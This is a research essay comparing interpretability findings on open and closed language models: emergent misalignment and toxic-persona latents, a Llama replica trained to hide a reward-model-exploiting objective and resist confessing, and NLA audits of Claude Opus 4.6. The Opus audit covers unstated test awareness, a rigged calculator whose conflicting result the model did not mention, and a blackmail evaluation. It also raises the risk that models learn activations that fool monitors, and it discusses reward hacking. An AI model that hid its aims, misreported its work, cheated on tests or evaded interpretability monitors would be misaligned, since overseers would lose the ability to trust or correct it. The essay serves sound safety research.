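The best example for comparing open and closed models is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it malicious in general. Earlier researchers had found this in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it to write insecure code. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) then looked for the cause using an SAE trained on 136 billion tokens, 17 times as many as were used for most of Gemma Scope's SAEs.

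1. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 bad answers. Eight sets gave wrong advice on subjects such as health or car maintenance, and one contained insecure code.
2. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that might bring out malice, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Of the 2.1 million latents, they kept the 1,000 whose average value had risen most.
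3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.
4. They steered the fine-tuned models away from the same ten latents, which reduced the misalignment.
5. They read the texts that activated each of the ten.

The most powerful latent, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona, responds to speech by morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play one. Several of the others concern sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with those characters' other habits.

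The rise in the toxic-persona latent separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It also gave early warning, rising noticeably when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

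A dictionary should be most useful in this kind of before-and-after comparison, and the researchers believe it got them to an answer faster than simpler methods would have, but they did not measure this. They also describe their study as a fairly easy audit, because they already knew about the behaviour, had a reliable test for it and compared models before and after a brief fine-tuning. The toxic-persona latent barely changed after fine-tuning on human-written data, even though this produced some malicious answers, mostly from models that had become slightly incoherent.

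OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* has since found an opposite effect by examining the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most during fine-tuning. Raising some of them made misaligned models behave well again, so a search for newly active latents would find only part of the cause. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, of the same team, use attribution in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025) to estimate how much each latent contributes to a particular answer.

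### The search for counterparts in open models

Andy Arditi, who also trained the gpt-oss dictionaries, looked for similar latents in two small chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Arditi did this work in May 2025, during Anthropic's fellowship programme, and stopped pursuing it after learning of OpenAI's study. The dictionaries are public, and anyone can browse the Llama latents on Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)* (2025) page.

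| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 2.1 million | 131,072 |
| Dictionary trained on | 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, using the base model | 500 million tokens, about 30% from chats and 0.5% from misaligned answers, using the chat models |
| Fine-tuning data | Nine sets of bad answers | Bad medical advice |
| Where latents were compared | All tokens of the test conversations | The last token before the reply |
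| First selection | 1,000 latents with the largest rise | 200 latents closest to the average shift in activations |
| Final selection | Ten, by steering | Ten, by human judgement with help from labels and steering |

"DAN" jailbreaks tell a model to act as a character with no safeguards. In Llama, Arditi found a latent that was active on versions that ask the character to be evil, and steering with it made the model propose mass destruction. Other latents in Llama responded to gaslighting, to requests to do the opposite of what the model normally would, and to text just before a discriminatory quotation. The latents in Qwen included ones for cruelty, fictional villains and sarcasm. When Arditi set ten latents to zero in each model, misaligned answers became less common but did not disappear.

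These latents resemble those in GPT-4o, where the toxic-persona latent also responded to jailbreaks and several others to sarcasm. But Arditi selected them partly because they looked relevant to misalignment, and anyone searching 200 latents for ones that look relevant has a fair chance of finding some. The steering and removal results are stronger evidence, since a latent that only looked relevant would be unlikely to change the model's behaviour in this way.

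Some details didn't match. The latents Arditi picked also became more active in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though less so than in the one trained on bad advice. An alarm based on them might therefore have been harder to calibrate than the one for GPT-4o. Arditi also trained extra dictionaries for one layer of Llama and found far fewer relevant latents with those trained on pretraining text than with those trained on chats. OpenAI had used only pretraining text and still found relevant latents, perhaps because its dictionary was so much larger.

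Researchers match latents between open models by running both models on the same text, but nobody outside OpenAI can match these latents to GPT-4o's this way. OpenAI could make this possible without releasing the dictionary by publishing the values of its ten latents on a public text collection. It already used public web pages and chats to interpret those ten latents.

### A hidden objective in Claude and in Llama

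In early 2025, Anthropic ran a blind auditing test, its first use of the Claude Haiku 3.5 version that secretly exploits reward-model flaws. It asked four teams to find what was wrong with the model, and three did. Outsiders could read about the model but couldn't examine it.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its training data. They used the same invented documents about reward-model flaws. They then taught the model to exploit the flaws by training it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, a simpler method than the reinforcement learning in the original. Finally, they trained it not to confess under questioning.

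The Llama copy revealed its secret less often than the original in two tests. The first asks the model to write the user's next message instead of its own, and the second asks it to continue a text about "the assistant" and its strange behaviour. The original mentioned reward-model flaws in 1.2% of samples on the first test and 11.4% on the second, while the copy stayed near zero on both. With 100 samples per test, only the second difference is convincing. A model with a true rate of 1.2% would produce no mentions in 100 samples about 30% of the time, but one with a rate of 11.4% would almost never do so.

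The researchers then tried Goodfire's public dictionary for Llama. They summed each latent's value at the start of the assistant's reply across the prompts in their preference data, then examined the top 20 latents. One, latent 30277, was active when the model acted on several of its learned habits, such as adding needless decimal places or recommending films, and also on the invented documents. The researchers conclude that an ordinary dictionary, not trained on the altered model, might still help in an audit.

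That conclusion needs some caution because, in the original Llama, the latent responds mainly to chemistry and technology, along with some text about AI. Its label would have given an auditor little reason to suspect a hidden objective. The researchers also already knew the hidden objective and used prompts from the model's training. They did not run an auditing game, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the latent would have helped an auditing team.

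Results on Claude were less encouraging. In an earlier Anthropic study, AI agents succeeded with an SAE only when its training text included the invented documents. In the later audit with NLAs, an SAE trained only on general text did not reliably help. Even on Llama, Sheshadri and colleagues found Goodfire's dictionary of little use in AuditBench.

Auditors of either model would be unwise to rely on a general-purpose SAE. But Goodfire's SAE for Llama had a latent that linked the learned habits, while the general-purpose SAE for Haiku had no such latent. The best layer may also differ between the models. The Llama latent came from layer 50 of 80, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier research on Haiku found a latent for reward-model bias just before the midpoint and none at later layers.

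### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions presented the user as a native Russian speaker long before the model replied in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw the same pattern in five transcripts, each in a different language. They suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

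In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. Both cases show how a developer can check an NLA against other evidence. In the first case, the best evidence was private training data, so an outsider with the same NLA would have had only a hypothesis.

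In the audit, researchers also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. For each transcript, they used the NLA to describe the activations at 50 random tokens in the model's responses. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. Another model graded the descriptions and agreed with human graders on 97% of a sample of 186.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives a figure of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. As a control, the researchers applied the same method to 50 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as a rough noise level,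 but with so few transcripts the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

The percentages also depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If the tokens were independent, a result of 26% would mean that about 0.6% of descriptions referred to a test:

1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26

Sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise the result to about 70%, without any change to the model. In one evaluation, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. The measure rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11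 evaluations they tried.

The open-model study by Nayan and colleagues used a different measure from the Opus study, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In the open models, linear probes still separated test prompts from others almost perfectly after rewording, whereas in Opus, realistic rewording tended to reduce awareness. A probe can use any difference between two sets of prompts, including their format, while the NLA measure counts only descriptions that refer to a test.

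Results from open and closed models agree better on whether these internal signals affect behaviour. Nayan and colleagues changed open models' behaviour on three tasks by steering them. According to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the signals in Opus 4.6 modestly increased some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic's explanation leaves room for doubt, because suspecting a test may be one of the ways the model recognises misuse.

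Outsiders could now make a closer comparison by applying Anthropic's published grading instructions to the public NLA for Llama 3.3 70B and using the same benchmarks. The two NLAs differ in quality, so the rates would still not be directly comparable, but researchers could see whether the same evaluations stood out.

### Which findings carry over?

One good example is enough to show that something can happen, but how often it happens depends on the model, its training and how people use it. Claims that something is possible, or that a method works, should therefore carry over between models more easily than claims about rates or particular latents. The cases mostly fit this expectation, with some exceptions among the claims about methods.

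| Claim | Closed model | Open models | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bad training can strengthen latents for villainous characters | Yes, in GPT-4o | Yes, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes |
| A model can represent that it is in a test without stating it | Yes, in Opus 4.6 | Probably, though probes may detect format | In outline |
| A general-purpose dictionary is unreliable for finding hidden aims | Yes, in Haiku 3.5 | Yes in AuditBench; one promising latent in the replication | Mostly |
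| A dictionary trained on pretraining text reveals persona latents | Yes, in GPT-4o | Far fewer than one trained on chats, in Llama | Partly |
| Asking about "the assistant" exposes the hidden objective | In 11.4% of samples | Almost never | No |
| A general-purpose dictionary has a latent linking the habits behind the hidden objective | No, in Haiku 3.5, though earlier research had located a latent for reward-model bias in the same model | Yes, latent 30277 in Llama 3.3 70B | No |

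The prompting test failed on Llama probably because of how the researchers had trained the model to keep its secret, so a result about a method can depend on details that have little to do with whether a model is open. Failures are most informative when the open test favoured the method. If a dictionary can't find a behaviour that researchers planted and that shows up readily, it is unlikely to find a subtler one. A failure with a small or badly matched dictionary is weaker evidence.

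Failing to find a behaviour in a small model is also weak evidence that a frontier model lacks it, because the small model may not have the ability the behaviour requires. The smallest models, for example, could not recognise when they were being tested.

Thresholds may not carry over between domains even within one model. In GPT-4o, the share of bad answers in the training data needed to cause mild misalignment was three times as high for code as for health advice. A safety threshold measured on an open model would be only a starting guess for a closed one.

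In the persona and hidden-objective cases, the first published result came from a closed model, and researchers then looked for it in open ones. These comparisons show whether closed-model findings recur in open models, but not whether open-model findings predict what researchers will find in closed ones. A fairer test would have researchers record what they expect to find in a closed model, based on open ones, before the developer looks. Developers also choose what to publish, so outsiders may never hear about open-model findings that did not hold in a closed system.

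### How far apart are open and closed models?

The gap between open and closed models in general ability is fairly small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) estimated in December that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity.

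The models that people study with dictionaries are further behind the frontier. Full suites of dictionaries exist only for models of up to 35 billion parameters, and even DeepSeek R1, the largest model with a single-layer dictionary, dates from January 2025.

The closed models in these comparisons aren't the latest either. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5 both date from 2024, and some newer open models with dictionaries are probably more capable. The comparison between GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model covers a wide gap in size, but it provides little evidence about systems trained since then with much more reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues expect that longer and broader training could require tools other than standard SAEs.

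### Rehearsal, or study of the wrong systems?

One argument for open work is that researchers should first test methods where they know the answer and anyone can check the result. Laboratories can then apply the successful methods to their own models. The replication of the hidden-objective model allows this kind of testing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that methods from the original experiment informed later audits of Anthropic's production models.

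Open work also seems to have influenced laboratories. OpenAI's team based its search for persona latents partly on earlier evidence that a few directions can control toxicity and refusal, including Arditi and colleagues' study of refusal in open chat models. Negative results on Gemma, some of them from outside researchers, helped persuade Google DeepMind to put less effort into SAEs. In both cases, open research affected what a laboratory tried next, and nobody had to assume that open and closed models were the same inside.

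The opposing view is that outsiders are studying the wrong systems, because they don't know how developers train closed frontier models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes this problem. Anthropic had found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other settings. Outside researchers didn't have Claude's weights or the details of its training, so they didn't know whether other models would do the same, and they had to reproduce the experiment on open models before they could investigate the cause.

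Some important evidence may also exist only inside a laboratory. Dubach worries that developers might reward models for activations that an NLA describes as harmless. A model could then learn to produce such activations instead of behaving well. Outsiders could demonstrate this on an open model, but they couldn't tell whether a developer had trained a closed model this way.

Outsiders can sometimes study the behaviour of closed models directly. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* applies the same questionnaire to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code. Because a study like this can compare how open and closed models behave, researchers need open models as substitutes only to explain the cause of the behaviour.

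The objection that results from open models may not carry over to closed ones is strongest when someone uses a result from Gemma to vouch for a current Claude or GPT model. It is weaker against tests of methods, provided that developers repeat the tests on their own models and publish both failures and successes. It also assumes that only closed systems matter. If the best open-weight models are only months behind, their safety is a reason to study them, and dictionaries for them would be useful even if nothing carried over to closed models.
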